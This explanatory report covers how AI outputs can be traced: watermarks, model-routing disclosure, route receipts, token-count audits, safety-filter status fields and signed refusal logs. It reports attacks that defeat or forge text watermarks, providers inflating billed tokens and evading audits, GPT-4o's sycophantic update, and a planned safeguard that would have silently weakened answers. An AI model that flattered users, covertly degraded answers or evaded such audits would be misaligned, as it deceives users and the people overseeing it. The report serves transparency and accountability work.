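OpenAI offers a public checker for images, audio and PDFs, but only research, academic and similar institutions can apply to use its text detector. Byrne reported on 2 December 2026 that Aaronson was "gratified" by the law but "disappointed" that the public still had no effective detection tools (*Despite the EU AI Act’s watermarking rule, AI firms struggle to recognise...*).

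Even with wider access to these detectors, some AI-generated text would go undetected. Dathathri and colleagues point out that a watermark works only if whoever runs the model applies it, which is hard to enforce for open models that people run on their own computers. Text without a watermark may come from one of these models, from an AI product that doesn't add one, or from a person.

### One fact or a longer message

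The marks described so far indicate only whether a particular provider's system was probably involved. Researchers call such a mark a zero-bit watermark, a term that *MirrorMark* (2026) applies to SynthID's tournament method. A multi-bit watermark also holds a message. Each bit is a 0 or a 1, so a 5-bit message can distinguish 32 possibilities and a 16-bit message 65,536.

In principle, a nine-bit message could hold a crude version of the per-request record. Five bits would be enough to identify one of Anthropic's 19 models. Two could record low, medium or high effort, and two could show whether a safety filter blocked, changed or rerouted the request, or took no action.

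These bits have to share the same limited evidence. Suppose the software divides a 400-word answer into nine parts of about 44 words, and raises the average score in a part to 0.6 to encode a 1 or lowers it to 0.4 to encode a 0. A reader with the key would get each bit right about 91% of the time, but all nine right only about 44% of the time, and one wrong bit could lead the reader to identify the wrong model. In an answer of 62 tokens, each bit would have about seven tokens.

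Researchers have better schemes than this one. *Every Bit, Everywhere, All at Once* (2026) adapts SynthID-Text so that each token contributes to every bit of the message, and tests messages of 16, 32 and 64 bits. The adapted version needed more tournament rounds than the original, and detection was best at around 100 rounds. *SimpleMark* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) limits how far marking may shift the model's word probabilities, then calculates the trade-off between message length and how reliably a reader can recover the message. A tighter limit makes the mark harder for outsiders to notice, but leaves less room for the message.

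A watermark carrying about 30 bits could give each of a billion requests a unique number. An investigator could use that number to ask the provider for the full record, much as a watermark in an image can lead to a stored content credential. But the number would also make every copied answer traceable to one conversation, which AI companies have ruled out for their current marks. Anthropic says its watermark cannot be traced to a person, organisation or chat, and OpenAI says its signals contain no details of the user or prompt.

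The detectors in use therefore cannot fill in most of the pharmacy's record. OpenAI's detector reports only whether it found a mark. With Anthropic's key, a checker can only estimate the likelihood that Claude partly wrote the text. Neither result shows the model snapshot, the effort setting or what a safety filter did. A company could add version information by giving each model its own key, but Anthropic describes its key as identifying Claude in general.

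Dathathri and colleagues describe another way to identify AI text, in which a provider stores everything its models write and searches it for a match. If the provider stored the metadata with the text, a match could lead to the whole record, which would reveal more than a watermark. But Dathathri and colleagues warn that storing every conversation raises privacy concerns.

### Marks in images

An image watermark is a pattern in the pixels, so it can survive a screenshot that removes a content credential. According to OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026), the company began adding Google's SynthID watermark to its images in May 2026 and kept the more detailed content credentials.

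OpenAI's public checker looks for both a watermark and a credential. If it finds only the watermark, the user learns that the image probably came from an OpenAI tool, but not the history that a credential might have contained. If it finds neither, the result is inconclusive. Heavy cropping or compression can make an image's watermark undetectable.

### How well marks survive editing

Text watermarks quickly become harder to detect when people rewrite the text. Rijo reports that in OpenAI's tests, the detection rate fell to 17% after a quarter of the words changed. Watermarks can be this fragile partly because each word's score depends on the words before it. In SynthID-Text, changing one word can also disrupt the scores of the next four.

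OpenAI and Anthropic both suggest that losing the watermark matters less after a thorough rewrite, since it is then debatable whether the text is still AI-generated. This reasoning is reasonable for questions of authorship but poor for investigating errors. If the customer paraphrased the pharmacy's answer in a message to a relative, the wrong dose would still have come from the AI system.

Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee (2026), in *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect*, show mathematically that the extra randomness in OpenAI's method makes its watermark harder to detect. In their model, a text has n tokens, edits leave the mark on a share of about 1/n^p of them, and the model's uncertainty about each token shrinks as 1/n^q. Larger values of p mean heavier editing, and larger values of q mean more predictable text. For very long texts, the basic form of textGrain can be detected only if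 p + q is below 1/2. Aaronson's method has the looser condition that 2p + q is below 1.

The difference is large when text is predictable. If q is 0.4, textGrain requires p to be below 0.1, while Aaronson's method requires only that it be below 0.3. Ignoring constant factors, the mark must therefore survive on about 40% of the tokens in a 10,000-token text with textGrain, compared with 6% with Aaronson's method. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee trace the loss to how textGrain builds its adjusted probabilities. They also construct another method that preserves as much randomness and remains detectable in some cases where textGrain does not, so a future version might avoid part of the loss.

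Omidi, Dong and Wang, in *Google's LLM Watermarking System is Vulnerable to Layer Inflation Attack*, prove that SynthID-Text's simple average score is vulnerable and report an attack that completely defeats the watermark. Their proof covers only that scoring method. Dathathri and colleagues describe several others, some of which detect the watermark better, so the result does not show that every detector based on SynthID-Text would fail.

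Forgery causes the opposite problem by making a text appear to come from a model that didn't write it. Dathathri and colleagues list it among the known weaknesses of watermarks like theirs. If someone forged Claude's mark on a leaflet that gave a dangerous dose, the detector would attribute the text to Claude, and Anthropic would need its own logs to argue that no Claude model had produced it.

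## How can a response show which model answered and how much computation it used?

The provider's response to the pharmacy's app can include facts that a watermark cannot carry, such as the model's name, the number of tokens and the effort setting. Providers already report many of these. But the "model" field can mean different things at different companies, and there is no agreed unit for the computation used to produce an answer.

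### Why a model name can be ambiguous

Google offers aliases like "examplechat-latest", the name the pharmacy's app requested. Schmalbach notes that Google switches these aliases to each new release, with advance notice, and recommends that most finished products use a specific stable model.

A provider can also change the model behind a name that doesn't look like an alias. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and users noticed that it had become sycophantic, flattering them and agreeing with them too readily. OpenAI then reversed the update. A log that contained only the name "GPT-4o" would not show either change.

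The name in a response is sometimes one the customer chose, not the model's own. In *Responses API returning deployment name instead of model name*, a question on Microsoft's support forum, Zairi (2026) described an app that used GPT-5 through Microsoft's Azure cloud service. Azure customers name each model they set up, and this one was called "gpt-5-01". Microsoft's older API returned the snapshot, "gpt-5-2025-08-07", but its newer one returned only "gpt-5-01". A Microsoft moderator replied that this was intentional, because it lets customers move to a newer model without changing their software. The response had no other field for the version, so the moderator advised customers to keep their own record of it.

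Even with a fixed snapshot, some conditions can vary, such as the effort setting, the system prompt and whether the model searches the web before answering.

### The GPT-5 router

OpenAI's GPT-5, launched in August 2025, made this problem visible to ordinary users. ChatGPT previously had a menu of models, which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called a "very confusing mess". GPT-5 replaced the menu with a router that chose a model for each question. Some of the models were fast and cheap, while others were reasoning models, which take longer and cost more because they write out intermediate steps before they answer.

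Many users had assumed that GPT-5 was a single model. Goldman (2025), in *GPT-5’s model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI*, reported complaints about worse performance and a loss of control, and some users suspected OpenAI of trying to deceive them. OpenAI brought back GPT-4o for pro users, fixed faults in the router and raised usage limits. Jiaxuan You, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois who studies routing, believed that the router sometimes sent parts of one question to different models, which could explain contradictions within an answer, but could not confirm this from outside OpenAI. A record of the models behind each answer would have shown whether this happened.

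The router also changed how much computation people received. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*, Altman said it had raised the use of reasoning models from under 1% to 7% among free users and from 7% to 24% among Plus subscribers.

About four months after the launch, OpenAI withdrew the router from free users and subscribers to its $5 plan but kept it for Plus and Pro subscribers. Users who lost the router got GPT-5.2 Instant, the fastest and cheapest model in its series, unless they chose a reasoning model. OpenAI said these users preferred the standard chat experience. The Decoder, citing WIRED, adds that long waits for reasoning models had reduced the number of daily users. For a while, then, the same question to ChatGPT could go to a reasoning model on one plan and a fast model on another.

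### When another model takes over

OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many providers, switches to a second model, called a fallback, when the first model's provider is down, has reached its usage limit or refuses a request because of its content. Schmalbach notes that OpenRouter's response includes the name of the model that answered.

Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* describes a more detailed record. Several Claude models have safety classifiers that can decline a request, and customers can ask the API to retry it on another model. In the documentation's example, Claude Fable 5 declines and Claude Opus 4.8 answers. The response lists Opus 4.8 as the model, marks the handover and includes token counts for both attempts. The API switches models only after such a refusal, so if the first model is overloaded, the customer gets an error.

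When an app displays an answer word by word as it arrives, as many do, software that reads only the first model name can still record the wrong one. If the classifier stops Fable 5 partway through, the opening message has already named Fable 5, and the second model's name comes later in the stream. For about an hour after a fallback, the API may also send later requests in the same conversation straight to the second model. The responses to those requests name the right model but contain no handover mark, because no model declined the requests.

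*Fallbacks*, a page about the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation software, explains that the software logs both the requested model and the one that answered. Testers can then tell whether a score for Fable 5 includes answers from Opus 4.8. OpenAI also reroutes some requests in its coding tool Codex, and OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes a message that users see when this happens.

Providers can also record the wrong model for a request. On 24 November 2025, Anthropic's systems counted some people's use of Sonnet as use of Opus, a more expensive model. Anthropic's *Model usage attribution issues* (2025) reports that the company fixed the error that day and reset usage limits for everyone.

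### What a route receipt contains

Schmalbach's route receipt, proposed in May 2026, would put these scattered facts into one record for each answer. Its main idea is to list what the customer requested next to what the provider delivered. The pharmacy's receipt might include the following lines, with invented values:

```
{
  "request_id": "req-7f3a91",
  "model_identifier_type": "moving_alias",
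  "requested_model": "examplechat-latest",
  "resolved_model": "examplechat-2026-11-20",
  "service_tier": {
    "requested": "priority",
    "effective": "default",
    "change_reason": "capacity"
  },
  "effort": {
    "requested": "low",
    "effective_status": "completed"
  },
  "fallback": { "status": "occurred", "reason": "capacity" }
}
```

The model names are the same as in the pharmacy's earlier record, but the service tier is new. The pharmacy asked for priority service, a faster and more expensive tier, but the provider was short of capacity, so it used the standard tier. The receipt records this as a fallback even though the model did not change.

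A full receipt has ten required fields: the format version, the receipt identifier, the request identifier, the time, the type of model name, any fallback, any safety action, the region, whether the answer was complete, and any redactions. If the provider withholds a fact, it must list the missing field under redactions and give a reason, such as privacy or a trade secret, so that the omission doesn't mislead readers. Optional fields cover the two model names, the service tier, effort, tools, retrieved passages, the chain of providers, and how long the record will be kept.

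Making the model names optional weakens the proposal, because a provider could issue a valid receipt showing that the pharmacy used an alias without revealing the snapshot behind it. The effort field can show that the provider downgraded the request, but not to what level. The format also has no standard fields for tokens, processing time or energy, although companies can add their own.

Schmalbach illustrates the receipt with Northstar, a fictional company whose software summarises contracts. One summary leaves out an exception to an indemnity clause (a promise to cover another party's losses). The receipt shows that no fallback occurred and that the customer got the tier it requested. It also shows that the alias pointed to a snapshot from 18 April, but Northstar had tested one from 2 March. The team can then check whether the software retrieved the right passage and run the contract again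 on the older snapshot. The newer model turns out to be the cause. Because this outcome is invented, the example shows how a receipt could narrow an investigation but gives no evidence of how often one would.

### What eight platforms disclose

Schmalbach also surveyed the documentation of eight AI platforms as it stood on 29 April 2026. All exposed some relevant facts, but none offered a portable record of the whole route that produced an answer.

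| Platform | What the survey found | What it did not find |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Service tier, web searches, citations | Separate record of what an alias led to; general fallback record |
| Anthropic | Service tier, web searches, token counts | General record of the exact version; full fallback record |
| Amazon Bedrock | Service tier, model chosen by the router | Web searches; region of each request |
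| Google | Stable and "latest" names, reasoning budget | Record of the route used |
| Microsoft Foundry | Notices about model versions, router settings | Record of the route used |
| OpenRouter | Routing settings, fallback model | Web searches; a single combined record |
| vLLM and SGLang (software for running models on one's own servers) | Settings and logs or metrics visible to the operator | Portable record |

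In the survey, Schmalbach compared platforms' documentation but did not measure how often aliases change or fallbacks occur. Schmalbach chose platforms whose documentation covered at least one routing feature. A missing entry means only that the documentation consulted did not describe such a field.

Other documentation fills some of the survey's gaps. Google Cloud's *GenerateContentResponse* lists the model version that generated the response, a timestamp and a response identifier, none of which appear in the survey's row for Google. Anthropic's fallback record, whose current version dates from July 2026, covers safety refusals.

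Eden AI, a company that passes requests to other providers, comes closest to offering a receipt for the route a request took. Its *Request Metadata*, published in August 2026, describes a record that customers can switch on for any language-model request. The record lists the model name the customer sent, how Eden AI interpreted it, every provider Eden AI tried, whether each attempt succeeded, and the region that served the request. In the documentation's example, OpenAI and Microsoft both offer the requested model, and the record shows that OpenAI answered. The record covers only Eden AI's own decisions, so it would not show whether OpenAI then switched the request to another model.

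A shared format could at least give disclosure fields the same names everywhere. Open Responses' *Reference Endpoints* (2026), part of an open specification for AI responses, requires fields for the service tier, reasoning settings and token usage. But a provider can leave the reasoning and usage values empty and still comply.

### Measures of computation

The table lists several ways providers and customers could describe the computation behind an answer, and compares them with the responses documented by OpenAI and by Anthropic's *Crear un mensaje*, the Spanish version of its API reference.

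| Measure | Main use | In OpenAI's response | In Anthropic's sample response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input tokens | Billing | Yes | Yes |
| Output tokens | Billing | Yes | Yes |
| Hidden reasoning tokens | Comparing evaluations, noticing a cut in reasoning | Yes | Yes |
| Effort setting | Repeating a test under the same conditions | Yes | No, only in the request |
| Service tier | Checking that the customer got the service it paid for | Yes | Yes |
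| Chip time | Measuring hardware use | No | No |
| Energy | Environmental accounting | No | No |

Hidden reasoning tokens are the intermediate steps that a reasoning model writes before its answer. Most large providers hide the full text of these steps, partly to stop competitors from training models on it, but still charge for it. *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025) cites a request to an OpenAI model that used 2,624 reasoning tokens for an answer of just over 300 tokens. Google bills the same way, and LangChain, a software library for building AI applications, lists a count of "thoughts" tokens among Google's usage fields.

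The effort setting influences how much a model reasons but doesn't fix the amount. With Anthropic's adaptive setting, Claude decides when and how much to think. The sample response in Anthropic's documentation reports zero thinking tokens with this setting on. ChatGPT added an "Answer now" button that lets users cut the reasoning short, so a request that began at high effort may end with little reasoning.

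A record should therefore include both the effort setting and the number of reasoning tokens. Suppose the pharmacy sends the same 50 test questions every week to one snapshot at high effort. If the average falls from 1,200 reasoning tokens to 400, the pharmacy has good reason to ask the provider what changed. A drop on one question would be much weaker evidence of a change, because the amount of reasoning varies from one attempt to the next.

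The service tier mostly concerns speed and price. OpenAI returns the tier it used, which may differ from the one requested. Anthropic also reports the assigned tier, because its "auto" option gives customers priority capacity only when some is available.

Chip time is the number of seconds a request occupies the provider's chips. The closest figure in OpenAI's response is the time between its creation and completion timestamps. That time can include waiting, and a chip can work on many requests at once, so it doesn't show how much of a chip's work was for one customer.

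### Why tokens don't convert simply into computation

The pharmacy's request used 1,840 input tokens and 62 output tokens at low effort. Suppose high effort would have added 1,200 reasoning tokens before an equally short answer. The provider charges $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, and bills reasoning tokens at the output rate.

A common rule of thumb estimates the computation as:

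operations ≈ 2 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the numbers in a model that training adjusts, and the rule counts those the model uses for each token. The table applies the rule to a model with 100 billion parameters and one with 10 billion, assuming the provider charges the same rates for both.

| | Low effort, large model | High effort, large model | High effort, small model |
|---|---|---|---|
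| Input tokens | 1,840 | 1,840 | 1,840 |
| Reasoning tokens | 0 | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| Answer tokens | 62 | 62 | 62 |
| Price | 0.43 cents | 1.63 cents | 1.63 cents |
| Estimated operations | 380 trillion | 620 trillion | 62 trillion |

High effort on the large model costs almost four times as much as low effort but takes about 1.6 times the computation. The small model has the same token counts and price as the large one but uses a tenth of the computation. Someone who saw only the tokens and the bill could not tell the last two columns apart, so the token count is hard to interpret without the model version. Even the version may not be enough, because many companies don't publish the size of their models.

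The rule is also rough. A model can process many input tokens in parallel but must generate output tokens one at a time, which usually uses the chips less efficiently. Providers often save the results of processing a repeated system prompt, so its tokens need far less new computation when it is reused. Different models may divide the same text into different numbers of tokens. In Anthropic's fallback example, one request has 535 input tokens on Fable 5 and 412 on Opus 4.8.

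### Energy per request

Energy raises the same difficulty. In *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?*, Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) treat the energy needed for an answer as proportional to its number of output tokens, based on two earlier studies and their own experiments. For the pharmacy, output grows from 62 tokens at low effort to 1,262 at high effort, so this approximation would put the energy about 20 times higher. The estimated number of operations grew only 1.6 times. The approximation ignores the long input, which matters a great deal when the answer is so short.

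The pharmacy would also need to know the energy per token for that model on that hardware to convert output tokens into watt-hours. OpenAI's and Anthropic's responses do not include it. Google estimated in August 2025 that the median text prompt in its Gemini apps used 0.24 watt-hours. A median is useful for public debate about AI's energy use, but it would assign the same energy to the pharmacy's request at low and high effort. A company that wants to account for its own use needs a measurement for each request, or at least an average for each model and effort setting.

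### Whether customers can rely on token counts

Providers charge per token and report how many tokens a customer used. Artola Velasco and colleagues show that this gives providers a financial reason to overstate the number. The same text can be split into tokens in several ways. A model might write "Damascus" as two tokens, "Dam" and "ascus". The provider could report four, "Da", "ma", "s" and "cus", and the customer would see the same word but pay twice as much.

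They express the provider's gain from a request as:

gain = payment for the reported tokens − cost of generating the answer − cost of preparing the false report

If splitting a word differently costs almost nothing, each extra reported token is almost all profit. Making providers disclose the probability of each token would expose unlikely splits, but Artola Velasco and colleagues found that a provider could still overcharge profitably with plausible-looking ones. They propose charging by the character, since "Damascus" has eight characters however the model divides it. They prove that, when the price of an answer is the sum of the prices of its tokens, only a price proportional to the number of characters removes the incentive to misreport splits.

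Charging by the character would not stop a provider from making answers longer. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The More It Says, the More You Pay*, studied providers that report the count correctly but secretly make the model write more. Their test sends each question twice, the second time with a request for a longer answer. A normal service then writes much more, while one that already pads its answers has less room to add text. In trials on four open models, the test wrongly flagged fewer than 2% of normal services.

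Chen and colleagues then tested 15 commercial services and flagged seven. This is evidence of undisclosed lengthening but not necessarily of fraud, because they count any hidden change that increases billable output, even one the provider made to improve its answers.

Hidden reasoning is harder to check because the customer has no text to count. *CoIn* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) notes that reasoning tokens often outnumber answer tokens by more than ten to one. It cites a test run of OpenAI's o3 model that used 111 million tokens and cost $66,772, so even a slight overstatement of the token count could be expensive.

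CoIn lets an auditor check the count of hidden reasoning tokens without reading all the reasoning. The provider turns each hidden token into a numerical fingerprint and hashes it. It then combines the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats this until one hash remains, which it gives to the auditor. Changing any fingerprint would change the final hash, so the provider can't alter the fingerprints afterwards without being detected. The customer picks some tokens at random, and the auditor checks that they belong to the original set.

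This prevents a provider from claiming more tokens than it has on its list, but the provider could still fill the list with junk. CoIn also uses small trained models to check whether the sampled tokens fit the surrounding reasoning and whether the reasoning fits the answer. In Sun and colleagues' experiments, it detected up to 94.7% of inflated counts. When the provider forged 10% of the tokens, the detection rate was 40.1%.

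CoIn needs the provider's cooperation, because only the provider can make the fingerprints. Other methods rely on statistics. *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (2025), for instance, presents a test that gathers evidence over many requests and, under certain conditions, is guaranteed to catch a provider that misreports its counts. But *Token Inflation* (2026) finds ways for dishonest providers to evade three recent auditing systems, and concludes that stronger guarantees would need evidence of the computation itself.

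## What should a response say about safety filters?

Suppose a customer asks a pharmacy's assistant for the maximum daily dose of paracetamol, and it replies, "Sorry, I can't help with that." The provider's filter may have blocked the question, the model may have refused it, or the pharmacy's hidden instructions may have ruled it out, but the customer sees the same reply in each case. The pharmacy needs to know which one was responsible because it could quickly rewrite its instructions, but only the provider can fix a faulty filter.

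### Where a safety measure can act

An input classifier can stop a question before the model answers it. The model can also refuse in its own words, because of its training or system prompt. An output classifier can reject a finished answer or cut one off partway through. The provider can also hand the request to a different model.

The table compares what the customer may see with what the pharmacy's software receives, based on Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* and the company's page on fallbacks.

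| Safety measure | What the customer may see | What Anthropic's API returns |
|---|---|---|
| A classifier stops the request before any output | The app's apology | Stop reason "refusal" and no text |
| The model refuses | The model's apology | Ordinary text |
| A classifier stops the answer partway | Half an answer, or the app's apology | Partial text, then stop reason "refusal" |
| Another model takes over | An ordinary answer | The second model's name and a handover mark |

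Customers are least likely to notice a switch of model, because they still get an answer. For the pharmacy's software, the model's own refusal is the hardest to recognise, because the only sign of it is the wording. Even a classifier's refusal is easy to miss, because Anthropic warns that it arrives as a successful response, so software that only counts errors won't detect it.

Some safety measures run after the answer is sent. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia et al., 2026) describes a short instruction that Anthropic adds after each of Claude's responses to have the model assess the conversation. Claude reports whether the request was potentially harmful, the kind of harm, a priority for human review, whether it refused, and a one-sentence explanation. On Claude Fable 5, this method caught 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged, and 94% of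 the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. For a given request, Anthropic can therefore hold a safety judgement that did not exist when the customer received the answer.

### What current APIs return

When one of Anthropic's classifiers declines a request, the response usually includes a short human-readable explanation and one of five categories: cyber harm, biological harm, help with developing competing AI models, attempts to extract the model's hidden reasoning, or general harms. If the refusal fits none of these categories, both fields are empty.

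At least six recent Claude models, from Haiku 5.5 to Fable 5.1, have safety classifiers. When a declined request goes to another model, the handover mark includes the refusal category. For some categories Anthropic recommends no second model, so the refusal stands under the default settings. If the app requests the whole answer at once and a classifier interrupts the first model, the API leaves out the unfinished text. The request then appears to have been refused before the model wrote anything, although the usage record still counts the discarded tokens.

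Companies report filtering in different fields. In 2025, Microsoft's Azure service rated the severity of hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm in prompts and answers as safe, low, medium or high, and marked whether it had filtered the content. Google's Gemini API could estimate how likely text was to be harmful in each category, from negligible to high, and it gave a block reason when it rejected a prompt. A "medium" rating therefore meant different things in the two services. OpenAI's API returned the finish reason "content_filter" when a filter removed text.

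The same event can have different names. If every Claude model in a chain of fallbacks declines, UK AISI's evaluation software records the final refusal as "content_filter", while Anthropic calls it a "refusal".

### ChatGPT's safety routing

In September 2025, OpenAI began switching ChatGPT users to another model when a message seemed sensitive. It had announced the idea earlier that month in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone*, a preview of 120 days of work on helping people in crisis and protecting teenagers. The news article *OpenAI to route sensitive conversations to GPT-5, introduce parental controls* reported that conversations with signs of "acute distress" would go to a reasoning model "regardless of which model a person first selected". OpenAI argued that these models spend longer on the context and are harder to manipulate. heise's *ChatGPT changes model for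 sensitive topics* reported that the company also faced US lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had assisted a teenager's suicide.

Users who had chosen GPT-4o soon noticed that some replies came from a different model. The Decoder reported that users had identified a stricter variant called "gpt-5-chat-safety". In a review, a user called Lex found that harmless emotional or personal messages and questions about the model's persona often went to this variant. Users also found what seemed to be a second variant that handled possible requests for something illegal.

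Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, responded in a statement that the software developer Willison (2025) reposted on 28 September. Turley confirmed that OpenAI was testing a safety router for "sensitive and emotional topics", a broader description than acute distress. The router assessed each message separately and switched models only temporarily. ChatGPT would name the active model if users asked.

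This did not satisfy many paying subscribers. Nield reported in *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers who accuse it of secretly switching* that they couldn't turn the routing off and often couldn't tell when it happened. One wrote that adults should be able to choose a model that suits their risk tolerance, and called the model menu "basically UI theater". Others found the routing patronising.

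OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) record that on 3 October the company began sending sensitive messages to an updated GPT-5 Instant for quicker replies. OpenAI judged that this faster model now handled signs of distress as well as the reasoning model did. Its *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) reports that the update, made with advice from more than 170 mental health experts, reduced responses that fell short of the company's standards by 65–80%. This supports OpenAI's case for using the updated model in a crisis, but doesn't show that the router was picking the right messages.

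OpenAI also added a note, "Used GPT-5", under some rerouted replies. A user in Diana's (2025) forum thread, *Behavior regression in GPT-4o narrative and psychological depth (Oct 2025)*, quotes OpenAI's help page, which calls this note the "source of truth" about which model handled a message. According to the page, a model's statements about itself can be wrong, which undermines Turley's earlier advice to ask ChatGPT.

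In the same thread, Diana scored GPT-4o's fiction at 14 out of 14 before early October and 4 out of 14 afterwards, and others blamed the drop on silent rerouting to save money. One person's ratings are weak evidence, and a real decline could also have come from a change to GPT-4o itself. A reliable note on each message would help separate these explanations, but only if users can find it. One participant reported that the desktop site showed the note only when the cursor was over a small icon, and that the mobile app didn't show it at all.

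In December 2025, OpenAI withdrew automatic switching from free users. Its announcement covered switching for reasoning and did not mention safety. The dispute over GPT-4o became much less important in practice on 13 February 2026, the date OpenAI had set for removing that model from ChatGPT.

### Five values that a record should keep apart

The pharmacy's example record contains "No action" for the output filter. This could mean that the filter checked the answer and found nothing, that it never ran, or that the service had no such filter. A clearer record would use one of five values.

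| Value | Meaning for the wrong dose | What the pharmacy could do next |
|---|---|---|
| Not present | The service has no output filter | Add its own check on doses |
| Not run | A filter exists but did not check this answer | Ask the provider why it was skipped |
| Ran and passed | The filter checked the answer and let it through | Look for the cause elsewhere, such as in the retrieved leaflet |
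| Ran and acted | The filter blocked, changed, cut off or rerouted the answer | Ask what the filter changed |
| Withheld | The provider knows the status but will not disclose it | Ask for the reason, or for an auditor to check |

Current formats do not fully distinguish these values. In Anthropic's responses, the field for refusal details is empty unless the stop reason is a refusal, so an empty field could mean any of the first three. Azure's and Google's ratings are more informative here, because a rating of "safe" or "negligible" shows that a filter ran.

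Schmalbach argues that a route receipt should record what did not happen, since "no safety intervention" is useful information. But the sample receipt for a fictional contract company gives the safety status as "none", which doesn't show whether a filter ran.

Each filter needs its own status value. The provider may have checked the pharmacy's answer for violence and self-harm without having any filter for doses, and a single "passed" would hide that gap. The pharmacy would also have to add the status of any filters in its own app, because the provider cannot see them.

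If the response reports "ran and acted", it should also say what the filter did. Cutting a sentence could explain the customer's complaint, whereas flagging the conversation for a human reviewer would not have changed the answer.

### Whether disclosure helps attackers

A filter's exact score shows someone trying to get past it how close each attempt came. But hiding all safety information also hides the filter's mistakes from the people they affect. Anthropic tried both openness and secrecy when it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026.

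Users could see when Claude Fable 5's cybersecurity and biology safeguards triggered a switch to Claude Opus 4.8. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reported that a journalist triggered the switch by asking "What is protein?" The same question got a normal response soon afterwards. According to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% in August to reduce false positives, but continued to block areas such as virology and toxicology. A pharmacy would want to know when this filter acts, because a question about the maximum dose of a medicine is close to toxicology.

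Anthropic planned to treat requests for help with building advanced language models differently, by weakening the answers without telling the user. Willison (2026) quotes the system card, which lists three ways to do this: changing the prompt, adjusting the model's internal calculations as it runs, or using a lightly retrained version. The user would still have seen the name Fable 5, so even an accurate model field would not have revealed the change.

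AI researchers objected that they could no longer trust their tests of Fable 5, because they couldn't tell whether a bad benchmark result meant that the model lacked the ability or that a safeguard had suppressed it. Anthropic reversed the policy the day after the release. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* that these requests would now fall back visibly to Opus 4.8 and that the API would give a reason for each refusal.

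Anthropic's explanation, which appears in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026), contains a serious argument for secrecy. People can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. Hiding the safeguard lets a provider target it more narrowly, with fewer false positives. Disclosure may therefore lead a provider to block more harmless requests. Anthropic still concluded that hiding the safeguard had been "the wrong tradeoff", because users should know which safeguards exist and why.

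One possible compromise is to publish only aggregate statistics. The system card estimated that the hidden safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. The share could be much higher for the affected organisations. If exactly 0.1% of organisations accounted for all the affected traffic and each sent an average amount of traffic, the safeguard would affect about 30% of their requests (0.03/0.1). If they sent ten times the average, it would affect about 3%. Aggregate figures can reveal a filter that blocks too much overall, but a customer can't use them to determine whether it affected a particular answer.

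Delayed release of exact filter scores suits investigators better than customers. A provider could keep the scores in its log and disclose them after replacing the filter. By then they would be less useful to an attacker but could still help explain an old incident. A customer whose question was blocked would need an answer sooner. If a filter stayed in use for years, its scores would also stay sensitive for that long.

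Naming a coarse category is the most practical option for the response itself. A label such as "biological harm" lets a researcher see why an ordinary question failed without revealing the threshold. The label gives attackers little extra help when a filter openly blocks a request, because they can already see that it failed. It helps them more when a filter secretly weakens an answer, but hiding the change also does more harm to honest users, who may rely on the answer without knowing it was changed.

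### Signed records of refusals

A status field in a response reaches only the customer who made the request. Regulators and researchers may want to know whether a provider's filters refuse harmful requests in general. Kamimura (2026), in *Verifiable AI Refusal Events using SCITT*, proposes a tamper-evident log for this purpose. The proposal cites a January 2026 incident in which xAI's Grok generated millions of harmful images while, in Kamimura's account, the provider claimed its moderation was working, a claim outsiders had no way to check.

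Under the proposal, the AI system must create an ATTEMPT record before any safety check begins. It later adds one outcome: DENY for a refusal, GENERATE for an output or ERROR for a technical failure. The provider signs each record and registers it with a separate service that keeps an append-only log and returns a receipt. The records contain a hash of the prompt instead of its text, so the log doesn't become a collection of harmful requests.

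An auditor can then check a simple equation:

attempts = refusals + outputs + errors

Suppose an image service registers 1,000 attempts, followed by 30 refusals, 965 outputs and 5 errors. If it fails to register ten of the outputs, ten attempts have no outcome and the auditor can see the gap. If it registers neither those outputs nor their attempts, attempts and outcomes both total 990 and the auditor sees no gap. Deleting the ten pairs after registration should leave traces in the separate log, but requests that never entered that log leave none. Kamimura acknowledges that the method cannot detect a system that bypasses logging altogether.

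The records also leave out much of what the pharmacy would need. DENY covers any refusal, whether it came from a classifier or from the model, and naming a category is optional. GENERATE does not show whether a filter checked the output. The format has no outcome for a switch of model, and it treats two outcomes for one attempt as an error. If one model refuses and another answers, the provider would have to register another attempt, add its own field or omit the refusal.

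The proposal is an Internet-Draft, a working document that an individual submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet. The IETF has not adopted it. SCITT, the log architecture the proposal depends on, became a published IETF document in June 2026. A separate draft by Sabey, also a work in progress, covers actions that AI agents refuse to take.

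The latest version of Kamimura's draft, dated 24 October 2026, lists no known implementations outside the organisation behind it. That organisation has published a proof of concept but has not assessed it against the draft. No regulator, court or auditor has yet accepted these records as evidence.

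## What do laws and logging standards require?

Governments have begun to require some of the facts in a per-request record. Most of the new laws concern marks on content, which help people recognise AI output. Others concern logs, which help investigators reconstruct what a system did. The biggest gap in both is ordinary text, like the text the pharmacy's customer received.

### The EU's marking rule

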